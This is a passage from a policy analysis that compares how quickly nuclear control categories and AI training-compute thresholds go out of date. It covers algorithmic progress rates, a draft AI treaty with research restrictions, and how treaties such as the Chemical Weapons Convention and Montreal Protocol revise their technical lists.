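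A stricter comparison would count from 1946 to the first large centrifuge plant and treat that plant as if it had already achieved the full saving. The halving time then falls to three years. The slowest AI estimate, from Patel and Han's small experiments, is 18 months. AI's compute requirements still fall faster, but only by a factor of two, and this pairing deliberately favours the nuclear side on speed. The evidence suggests that compute requirements fall several times faster than enrichment's electricity requirement did, and perhaps more than ten times faster.

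### Why the nuclear categories lasted

Some of the nuclear categories did not last at all. But the safe rating for denatured fuel was mostly an error, and how fast a technology changes has little effect on how soon someone notices an error. The first premise therefore holds only for categories that were roughly right to begin with.

Even those lasted partly because of policy. Most countries that could enrich uranium did not want a bomb, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave them reasons not to build one. Secrecy probably contributed less. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz describes Toby Ord's study of how Soviet spies got around the Manhattan Project's security. Ord concludes that key ideas about AI would leak at a similar rate even from a laboratory as well guarded as Los Alamos.

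Governments also repaired the nuclear controls when they failed. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how international inspectors at first focused on facilities that governments had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a weapon despite the inspections, which shocked governments into strengthening them greatly. Baker finds no known major failure of the stronger system. The number of years the nuclear controls have lasted therefore partly reflects these repairs.

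The AI rates come from very different conditions, in which rich companies compete for customers and many researchers publish their methods. Enrichment might have spread much faster under those conditions. Kemp found that independent teams needed two years on average to complete a simple centrifuge design, so wide use within about a decade of invention seems possible. A strict AI treaty would also slow the improvement of AI methods. The technical difference between the two cases is therefore probably smaller than the difference in the historical record.

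### Whether methods would keep improving under a limit

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that almost all the evidence supports the second premise as a description of recent years. Using that premise to predict how long a legal limit will last is riskier, because the limit may change the rate.

Researchers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better methods, and some inventions require training large models. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) argues that restricting compute may therefore slow algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues add that a method whose advantage grows with scale can look unimpressive in a small test, so researchers who cannot run large tests might never discover how good it is.

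This protection applies only to rules that stop large runs, not to reporting laws such as California's. Barnett thinks that even with a ban, governments would also need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

Even a small developer with $500,000 to spend on chips can do training runs large enough to benefit from most of the progress. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, which cost about that much in 2025, could complete 10²² FLOP in about a week. That is close to the 1.3 × 10²² FLOP at which Gundlach and colleagues place their full 3,360-fold gain. For tiny runs, which are far too small to matter here, they estimate only a 20-fold gain over a decade. That is 1.35× a year, and at that rate a tenfold margin would last nearly eight years.

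Progress also comes in jumps, which the formula averages out. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A jump of that size would immediately reduce a tenfold margin to 1.4. Gundlach and colleagues put the Transformer's gain at about 77-fold for training runs of the size common in 2017, nearly enough to use up two tenfold margins. Regulators would have years of warning if margins eroded steadily, but might have almost none before a new design.

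The rate could also rise. Barnett points out that a model able to automate AI research could speed up the improvement of methods just by running, and a limit on training does not restrict running a model. If the yearly factor were 3 in the first year and 6 in the second, a tenfold margin would last 20 months instead of 25.

### When cheaper inputs break a rule

The third premise is the weakest because it confuses a fall in price with a fall in quantity. Only a fall in the quantity of compute needed lets a dangerous run stay below a compute threshold. A ban on all enrichment doesn't have this weakness. But if the 1946 plan had banned only plants that drew more than a certain number of megawatts, the centrifuge would have let plants enrich uranium below that limit, just as better algorithms let dangerous runs stay below a compute threshold.

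Scarce chips can help enforce a limit, but the number set as the limit can still go out of date. Baker notes that advanced chips come from a highly concentrated supply chain, while uranium deposits and nuclear facilities are more widely spread. The planners of 1946 also expected scarce ore to be a bottleneck, but prospectors proved them wrong. Chips look like a more reliable bottleneck for a while, because Barnett thinks it unlikely that anyone will soon learn to make them without today's enormous factories. He suggests selling small buyers remote access to chips rather than the chips themselves, to keep the hardware in a few places. But a government that expected a ban might stockpile chips.

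Better defences could make an old ability less dangerous and so extend the life of a limit. If defences multiply the compute at which danger begins by d each year, the formula becomes

t = ln(m) / (ln r − ln d)

With a tenfold margin, r = 3 and d = 1.5, the limit lasts 3.3 years instead of 2.1. If d is as large as r, the limit never fails. Nobody knows d, and it surely differs from one danger to another. Pilz and colleagues, who are hopeful about defending computer systems, doubt that even a very capable protein model would easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one. Scher and colleagues are more pessimistic about computer security. They think defenders may eventually secure all critical systems, but that AI will probably be able to attack those systems before it has finished hardening them.

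A single compute limit could therefore stay useful against cyberattacks for years after it had stopped being useful against biological weapons. This seriously complicates any attempt to give one date on which a limit fails, though the limit would still fail against the danger with the weakest defences.

### Scholars on the limits of the analogy

Hatz reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Writers in this literature commonly object that AI is software rather than a physical material, that it changes unusually fast, and that private firms lead its development. They add that compliance is hard to monitor and that governments have no shared view of the danger like the one that followed Hiroshima. Several of these objections are to copying the IAEA, and in that debate the point about speed is usually that AI changes faster than institutions can respond. How quickly a boundary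 goes out of date is a separate question, because it doesn't depend on the institution's speed. An agency could be too slow to succeed even with a durable rule, or fast enough to cope with one that needed changing every year.

Hatz concludes that the analogy can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it supplies concepts, helps identify policies that are likely to fail, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. A comparison of decay rates is meant to measure those differences. A more damaging problem, which Hatz attributes to Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the Baruch Plan, is that nuclear history offers only one case. Nobody can rerun it without the Cold War, or with a commercial market for small centrifuges, so a nuclear "rate" describes only one sequence of events.

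Baker is more optimistic, and thinks that with enough preparation, checking an AI treaty could become no harder than tasks nuclear inspectors have already managed. He admits that some nuclear methods, such as collecting the particles that enrichment plants scatter, have no obvious equivalent for AI. His argument also concerns training on thousands of specialised chips. If methods improve until a dangerous model needs only a few dozen, his comparison with nuclear inspection will no longer apply to it.

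### Comparing kinds with kinds and numbers with numbers

Most comparisons are between a numerical AI threshold and the whole 1946 list, which consists mainly of kinds of activity. An AI list organized by kind of activity would look more like the exemptions in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. It would let officials permit work such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations, in some cases even when the work involves runs so large that they would otherwise be banned.

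Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model resembles the 1946 three-problem test. A model meets the definition if it can cause catastrophic harm directly, if it can substantially help to develop a model that does, or if somebody could modify it to do either. Like the 1946 test, the definition covers indirect contributions and later alterations, and better algorithms would not make it out of date. But nobody can apply it with confidence to a model that does not yet exist.

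The entries on such a list would fail in steps, much as the nuclear ones did. "Narrow scientific models" is an obvious candidate for the safe side, but it could turn out to be the AI equivalent of denatured fuel. Pilz and colleagues note that tools similar to AlphaFold could play a crucial role in developing biological weapons. If so, the entry would be wrong from the start. Cheaper training would not have caused the mistake, but it would let more people exploit it.

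A safe AI activity seems clearly quicker to alter than a safe nuclear one. The consultants called large power reactors safe partly because turning their fuel into a few bombs would take two or three years. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose weights are public, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Fine-tuning it with 1 per cent as much compute would take 16 H100s about three weeks. A list that relied on alterations being slow would therefore have a very small safety margin, although three weeks of fine-tuning would not necessarily make this particular model dangerous.

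The evidence that a list of safe kinds of AI activity would go out of date faster than its nuclear counterpart is suggestive at best. Several of the 1946 judgments about nuclear activities are still right after eighty years, though one was wrong within days. No such AI list has a long enough record to compare.

The numerical comparison is much clearer. The nuclear counterpart of a compute threshold is the line at 20 per cent enrichment. Estimates of the lowest enrichment usable in a practical weapon have stayed at roughly 10 to 12 per cent since 1954, because they depend mostly on the physics of uranium. In the formula, r is therefore close to one and the line has almost no decay. If danger begins at 12 per cent, as Kemp and colleagues think, the line had a margin of only 0.6 from the beginning, so it was always a bad line but has not gone out of date.

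The 20 per cent line is also meant to keep civilian fuel some distance from weapons-grade uranium, but better enrichment techniques have made that gap easier to close. Raising enough 20 per cent fuel to 90 per cent for one bomb takes roughly 460 SWU. This would use about 1.15 million kilowatt-hours with gaseous diffusion, but only about 23,000 with modern centrifuges, or roughly what two American homes use in a year. The enrichment industry took half a century to achieve that fiftyfold reduction. If the compute needed for a given AI ability falls threefold each year, it falls fiftyfold in three and a half years.

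## Whether every fixed boundary needs revision, and how to build it in

The 20 per cent enrichment line has hardly gone out of date since 1954, while a compute threshold can lose a tenfold margin in a year or two. Fixed boundaries therefore need revision at different rates, and some may not need it at all. Those least likely to need it are total bans and rules that ban something by its purpose, because neither contains a number that technical progress can make obsolete.

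### Bans by purpose and total bans

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. According to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), members promise never to develop, produce or keep germs or toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Genetic engineering hardly existed when diplomats drafted this, but the wording covers an engineered virus as fully as anthrax.

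The wording has lasted because it leaves the hard judgement to whoever applies it. A laboratory growing anthrax may be making a vaccine or a weapon. The convention has no inspectors to work out which, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme for years after joining. Better wording would not have prevented that. The consultants of 1946 rejected a ban on atomic bombs for much the same reason, since inspectors would have had to judge motives.

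Governments also meet every five years to review the convention and work on how to apply it. Scher and colleagues note that these meetings strengthen the convention through non-binding measures because formal amendments are rare.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not come into force, forbids every nuclear explosion. A total ban has no numerical limit to dispute, although governments have disagreed about whether a very small chain reaction counts as an explosion. Even a total ban can slowly lose its effect. A test ban hinders the design of new warheads because designers need tests, but as computer simulation improves, designers with data from past tests depend less on new ones.

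Total bans work best for things that few people want for peaceful reasons, such as nuclear explosions, but many people want AI training for such reasons. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to stop making AI chips and destroy the existing ones. Scher and colleagues considered this and estimated that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild the capacity to train a dangerous model. They chose to keep the chips, under monitoring, so that people could keep using existing AI.

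Not every fixed boundary needs revision. A boundary can last for decades if it names a purpose, forbids everything, or depends on stable physics. But a rule that names a purpose needs constant judgement about cases, and forbidding everything often means giving up too much.

### An AI rule by purpose or ability

A purpose rule for AI might forbid training a model for making weapons. That would cover a model built to design pathogens, but most concern is about general models, which have no single purpose. A company may train one to help biologists and programmers, and the same abilities would help an attacker.

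Rules based on purpose also fail to cover accidents. An international protocol bans laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, but Scher and colleagues point out that this wording doesn't stop anyone from making such a weapon by accident. Accidents are one of their main fears about AI.

A rule based on a model's measured ability would not require regulators to judge motive. A regulator could make developers pause at set points during training, run agreed tests, and continue only if the model scored below a limit. Better algorithms would not make the rule out of date, since it would apply to any model that reached the limit, however little compute it took to train.

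The difficulty would move to the tests, because somebody has to choose them, decide which score is dangerous, and check that the testers tried hard enough to get the model's best performance. A new way of prompting can make an old model do much better, so a model that passed in January might fail the same test in June. Some cases would also be awkward, such as a model that helps a trained biologist considerably but is little use to a beginner. The regulator would have to settle these one by one, and developers could not be sure of the answer before spending money on a model.

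The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues combines a limit on what an AI can do with a limit on compute. It forbids developing artificial superintelligence, which it defines as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that ability, so the draft presumes that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and exceeds its compute limits is trying to build a superintelligence.

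The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar structure. It bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, and separately lists chemicals that members must declare and open to inspection. The list still needs revision, but this arrangement seems best because a gap in the list weakens inspection without making a weapon legal.

### Slowing the research instead

Governments could also make a limit last longer by slowing the research that weakens it. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that argues against building superintelligence under present conditions. They want to stop its development until people know how to build it safely, which they think could take decades. Their draft sets three limits.

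| Limit | Level | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Strict Threshold | 10²⁴ FLOP | No training above it |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10²³ FLOP | No further training above it on an existing model |
| Monitored Threshold | 10²² FLOP | Training above it needs approval and monitoring |

The middle limit deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴ FLOP in training. Governments can't recall the published weights, but they can try to stop anyone from training those models much further.

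Officials could not change these limits one at a time. The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. A cluster of that size would take about two years to reach the ban's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, which makes secret cheating impractical. If officials lowered the threshold to 10²³ FLOP, the same chips could reach it in about ten weeks. Officials would probably also have to lower the limit on unmonitored clusters, but Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be hard to find.

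#### Who could change the thresholds

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. A technical body under a Director-General would run it and propose new thresholds, which either country could veto. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General could change a threshold at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Other countries would have no veto. They could leave with a year's notice, but would have to give up their large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or let the council's members see them disabled.

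The council would also hold a review conference every three years. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention hold theirs every five years, and Scher and colleagues say even three may be too long for AI.

They argue that requiring both countries' consent protects the thresholds from short-term pressure to relax them. That is true of a vote to raise a threshold, but an unchanged threshold also becomes looser in effect as methods improve. Suppose a new invention leads the Director-General to lower the ban's threshold from 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²³ FLOP. If one of the two countries objected, the old limit would return a month later.

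The draft provides a good way to notice when its limits are going out of date. The technical body could test models trained within those limits to see what a given amount of compute now produces.

#### The ban on research

Scher and colleagues would restrict four kinds of research: better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train outside monitored facilities or evade the thresholds, better ways to make AI chips, and better chip designs. Officials would class each restricted activity as either controlled (monitored) or prohibited. Applied work, such as medical diagnosis or robotics for particular tasks, would remain unrestricted.

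The restrictions could achieve more than frequent reviews. If they reduced the yearly saving in compute from 3× to 1.3×, a tenfold margin would last almost nine years instead of about two, according to the formula for how long a margin lasts.

Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea, but they defend it because AI improves through both more computing and better methods, so if only one is limited, AI can still improve through the other. They also worry that an approach outside present-day machine learning might need far less computing, which would make any threshold on training compute much less useful.

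One objection is that the restrictions would limit free speech. American law has treated information about making atomic weapons as secret by default since 1946. In 1979 the government tried to stop The Progressive magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the law is constitutional. A ban on AI research would affect far more people, in a field where researchers have already published much of what they know.

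Enforcement would be hard too. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, and governments could plausibly keep track of that many. But some 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge. Scher and colleagues admit that a project on an alternative kind of AI might involve only a few researchers with ordinary computers.

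Interviewing researchers and monitoring their employment would also give governments powers that they could abuse. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because a private company that built a superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. This will persuade readers who expect superintelligence soon, but others will notice that governments would have these powers over researchers from the first day, whether or not superintelligence was near.

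The list of restricted research is also a boundary that would go out of date, which is why the draft lets officials revise it. The list would also have to cover a lot of ordinary work. Patel and Han found that better data had saved more training compute than better recipes, and the draft includes selecting and generating training data among the methods used to create advanced models. Companies also select and generate training data for harmless products. A research ban would therefore let governments revise the compute limit less often, but they would have to maintain a second, vaguer boundary.

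### How existing rules change

Governments have been revising technical rules for decades. The main procedures for doing so differ in who decides on a change, how long it takes, and whether a country can refuse it.

| Design | Who decides | Time for a change | Can a state refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group lists | Member governments, by consensus | No fixed time; a revision about every three years | Yes, any member can block a change |
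| Annexes to the IAEA's Additional Protocol | The IAEA's Board of Governors, advised by experts | Four months after the Board's decision | No, if it has a protocol in force |
| Chemical Weapons Convention lists | All members by silence, or their conference by vote | About a year if nobody objects | It can force a vote but cannot opt out |
| Montreal Protocol adjustments | A meeting of the members, by two-thirds vote if consensus fails | Six months' notice, then about eight months | Only by leaving the protocol |
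| Sunset clause | Whoever has to renew the rule | A date fixed in advance | Anyone who can block renewal can end the rule |
| Automatic index | Nobody, once the rule is in force | None | Only by changing the rule itself |
| Review after a triggering event | Whoever confirms that the event has happened | Depends on the procedure that follows | Depends on the procedure that follows |

#### Two copies of one nuclear list

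The Nuclear Suppliers Group is an association of countries that export nuclear equipment. Its "trigger list" names items that members should sell only if the buyer accepts IAEA inspection. The group published the guidelines containing this list in 1978 and had revised them 14 times by 2019, according to Goodman and Stern (2023) in *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol*. It has also revised its separate guidelines for dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary uses, 11 times.

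The Additional Protocol is a 1997 model agreement that gives IAEA inspectors more information and access. One of its two annexes copies the trigger list of April 1994. Negotiators expected the annexes to need updating and argued in 1996 about who should do it. Some wanted every state to approve each change, but others thought this too cumbersome. They settled on a Belgian compromise, under which the Board can amend the annexes on the advice of an expert group that any IAEA member may join.

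Goodman and Stern report that by 2023 nobody had formally proposed an amendment to the annexes. The suppliers had changed their own copy of the list many times over the same period. Yet the annexes should have been easier to change, because the Board can bind every country that has a protocol, while the suppliers need all their members to agree.

One likely reason is that exporters and customs officers use the suppliers' list to decide which sales to allow, so a mistake in it soon causes trouble. The annexes only determine what countries must report. The wording may matter too, since the Board "may" amend the annexes but has no duty to consider doing so.

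*The Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* (Mayhew, 2023) describes a study in Vienna of 38 technologies that the annexes omit or cover poorly, 12 of which were presented as case studies. For example, the entry on reprocessing concentrates on one chemical method and leaves out the electrorefiners that some newer methods use. Another entry identifies reactor pumps by an American engineering standard that has since changed, so a country could follow the entry and report the wrong pumps.

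Mayhew warns that if nobody uses the update clause for long enough, invoking it will become a political act, whatever the technical case. Requiring a review every few years would avoid this, because nobody would have to justify asking for one.

#### The nerve agents of 2018

The lists in the Chemical Weapons Convention are easier to change than its main text. A full amendment needs a special conference at which no member votes against it, followed by ratification. *Article XV Amendments* provides a quicker route for the lists. The head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) evaluates a proposal within 60 days of receiving it, and the organisation's Executive Council makes a recommendation within 90. The recommendation stands unless a member objects in the next 90 days, in which case the proposal goes to the next conference of all the members. A successful change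 takes effect 180 days after the OPCW announces it.

In March 2018 somebody in Salisbury, England, used a nerve agent that was on none of the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists. A second exposure nearby in June killed one person. Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023) records what followed. On 16 October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of chemicals, and the Council supported the proposal on 14 January 2019. One member objected, but the conference adopted it on 27 November, along with a separate Russian proposal that the four countries had discussed in the meantime.

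Both changes took effect on 7 June 2020, according to OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020). The first took effect nearly 20 months after it was proposed, about eight months later than it would have without the objection. The Canada Treaty Series gives a date eight months later for Canada, perhaps because Canada needed time to update its national rules.

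China Daily reported that the OPCW's head, Fernando Arias, called this the first change to the annex on chemicals in the history of the convention, which was then 22 years old. A Russian chemist had revealed these agents in the early 1990s, before the convention came into force, so their absence looks more like a mistake in the original list than a sign that the list had gone out of date. The omission did limited harm to the ban, because keeping the agents as weapons was illegal whether or not they were listed.

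#### The ozone treaty

The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* limits chemicals such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Members can tighten the limits by an "adjustment", which binds all of them without ratification. If they can't reach consensus, an adjustment needs two thirds of the votes, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. Adding a new chemical is harder because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

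Members of the Montreal Protocol have adjusted its limits seven times, most recently in 2018. The original text would have halved consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, but the adjustments required richer countries to stop almost all use of them from 1996. The Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) shows that changes agreed in June 1990 took effect the following March. The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) describes a later set that also took effect after about eight months.

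The protocol requires a scientific assessment at least every four years, so tighter limits come up for discussion without anyone having to request that. Members can adjust both the limits and the figure for how much damage each chemical does. A compute rule could similarly let regulators change how much weight they give to computing done after training.

AI regulators could not count on the same success. Chemical companies had substitutes to sell, so some of them stood to gain from tighter limits on CFCs. An AI company that wants to train a larger model has no obvious substitute for compute.

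### Sunsets, indexes and triggers

A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless somebody renews it, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will look at the evidence. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had a mild version, which made its members decide after 25 years whether to continue it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely and so gave up the chance to decide again. When the main American export control statute expired in 2001, the President kept the controls in force under emergency powers.

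An ordinary sunset clause also has the wrong default for a safety limit, since a deadlock leaves no limit. A drafter could instead have the limit fall by a stated factor on the fixed date unless the reviewers voted to keep it unchanged. A deadlock would then block some of developers' harmless work, which is usually a smaller mistake than allowing a dangerous model.

An index changes the number by a formula, as many tax laws do to adjust for inflation. A compute limit could fall to a third of its previous level every year without a vote. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would fall to about 4 × 10²¹ after five years, well below the level at which Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring.

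Algorithmic progress is much harder to measure than inflation. If the limit fell 3× a year while the compute needed for a given ability fell 10×, a tenfold margin would last about 23 months, compared with 12 under a fixed limit. If the compute needed actually fell only 2.1× a year, the limit would be six times stricter than necessary after five years. An index is therefore better as a default between reviews than as a replacement for them. Legislators would also have to decide what the limit was for, since a law aimed at the newest models would need an index that rose.

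Some reviews are triggered by an event. In the early 1990s inspectors discovered how much Iraq's secret nuclear programme had relied on imports, including goods with ordinary industrial uses, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group created its dual-use controls in response. An AI law could require an immediate review if a model trained below the limit showed dangerous abilities in a test, or if a new method cut the compute needed by a factor of five. This would help with sudden jumps, which can't be predicted when review dates are set.

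Waiting for harm before revising an AI boundary would be a poor approach, because by then the model's weights might already be public. Revising it earlier depends on developers reporting what they find, and a company that discovers a fivefold saving has good commercial reasons to keep it secret. The law would have to require the report and protect the company's secret.

### How low the limit has to start

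The longer the interval between reviews, the lower the limit must be. Suppose reviewers set a new compute limit every T years, each limit takes L years to become law, and the compute needed for a dangerous model falls by a factor of g each year. The risk is highest just before a new limit takes effect, T + L years after reviewers chose the old one, when a dangerous model needs g^(T+L) times less compute than it did then. Each limit must therefore be below the compute a dangerous model needs when reviewers choose it, by a factor of at least g^(T+L).

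| Review every | Time to enact | Starting margin at 3× a year | Starting margin at 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 3 | 10 |
| 1 year | 4 months | 4 | 22 |
| 1 year | 1 year | 9 | 100 |
| 3 years | 1 year | 81 | 10,000 |
| 4 years | 14 months | 290 | 150,000 |

The last row uses roughly the Montreal Protocol's timetable, which suited chemicals whose effect on the ozone layer did not change from year to year. That timetable would be useless for a boundary based on training compute.

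In the middle row, if danger begins today at 10²⁶ FLOP, the limit would have to start at about 10²⁵ FLOP for a rate of 3× a year and 10²⁴ for 10×. Scher and colleagues also chose 10²⁴ for their ban. With a review every three years and the same delay, the 10× rate would require a limit of 10²² FLOP, which would cover university laboratories and many small firms.

The formula depends only on the sum of T and L, so cutting six months from the time it takes to enact a limit helps as much as cutting six months from the interval between reviews, without requiring more reviews. Shortening the delay from a year to the four months of the IAEA annexes (second row) reduces the starting margin from 9 to about 4 at the slower rate and from 100 to about 22 at the faster one. Giving an agency the power to change the limit would often help more than asking it for more frequent reports. In California, for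 example, recommendations are made yearly, but only the Legislature can act on them.

Sastry and colleagues proposed in 2024 that governments review their compute thresholds at least once a year. The calculation supports yearly review as a minimum, if officials can also act within a few months. A review every three years is too slow at either rate unless somebody can change the limit between reviews.

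The formula assumes steady progress and a known danger level, and governments can't count on either. A jump like the 7.2-fold saving that one estimate attributes to the Transformer would raise the necessary margin from 9 to 65. Keeping a margin that large at all times would be very burdensome when the jump might not happen for a decade, which is the main argument for adding an emergency power to a regular review.

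### What revision costs

Every review gives companies and governments another chance to lobby. Mayhew cites an IAEA committee that tried to strengthen inspections from 2005 to 2007 but was hampered by being political from the outset. For the annexes, the paper recommends a technical group that keeps governments informed as it works, so that no Board member sees the proposals for the first time at the vote. Such a group would help with AI too, but technical expertise can't fully settle where to set a threshold. The choice between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP depends partly on how much risk people will accept, and experts have no special authority on that.

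Frequent changes also make planning harder. A company may order chips and build a data centre years before it trains a model, and could then find that the planned run has become illegal. Regulators can reduce this problem by publishing the limit's expected path in advance and by treating existing work separately. After the 2019 changes, the OPCW let existing facilities keep working with the newly listed chemicals if their governments declared them by 2 October 2020. But an exemption for AI runs already under way, or a long notice period, adds to L and so requires a lower limit from the start. At the rates measured for AI, it is hard to give developers both a generous limit and a long period of certainty.

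Governments dislike signing up to duties that others can expand later. In 1992 the IAEA's Board would not accept a universal duty to report nuclear exports, so the agency had to begin with a voluntary scheme. Treaties have dealt with this by limiting what the quick procedure can change. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows it for the lists and other technical or administrative matters, and the Montreal Protocol allows it for the limits on chemicals that members have already agreed to control. An AI agreement could do the same by letting officials change a threshold within a stated range and requiring every government's consent to go outside it. At 10× a year, though, a range lasting three years would have to span a factor of a thousand, which governments might see as little different from an open-ended duty.

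Finally, revision can turn into steady loosening, as it did with the American limit on supercomputer exports. Congress made presidents justify the increases in writing, but such a requirement is not enough if nothing happens when the reasons are poor.

A better protection is to make limits easier to tighten than to loosen. A regulator could lower a limit on its own authority but need the legislature's consent to raise it. Mistaken restrictions would then tend to stay in force, so reviewers should also have to look for controls that no longer do any good. Mayhew gives nuclear-grade graphite, listed in the IAEA annexes, as a possible example. It has become so much easier to obtain since 1997 that an expert group might well decide countries no longer need to report it.
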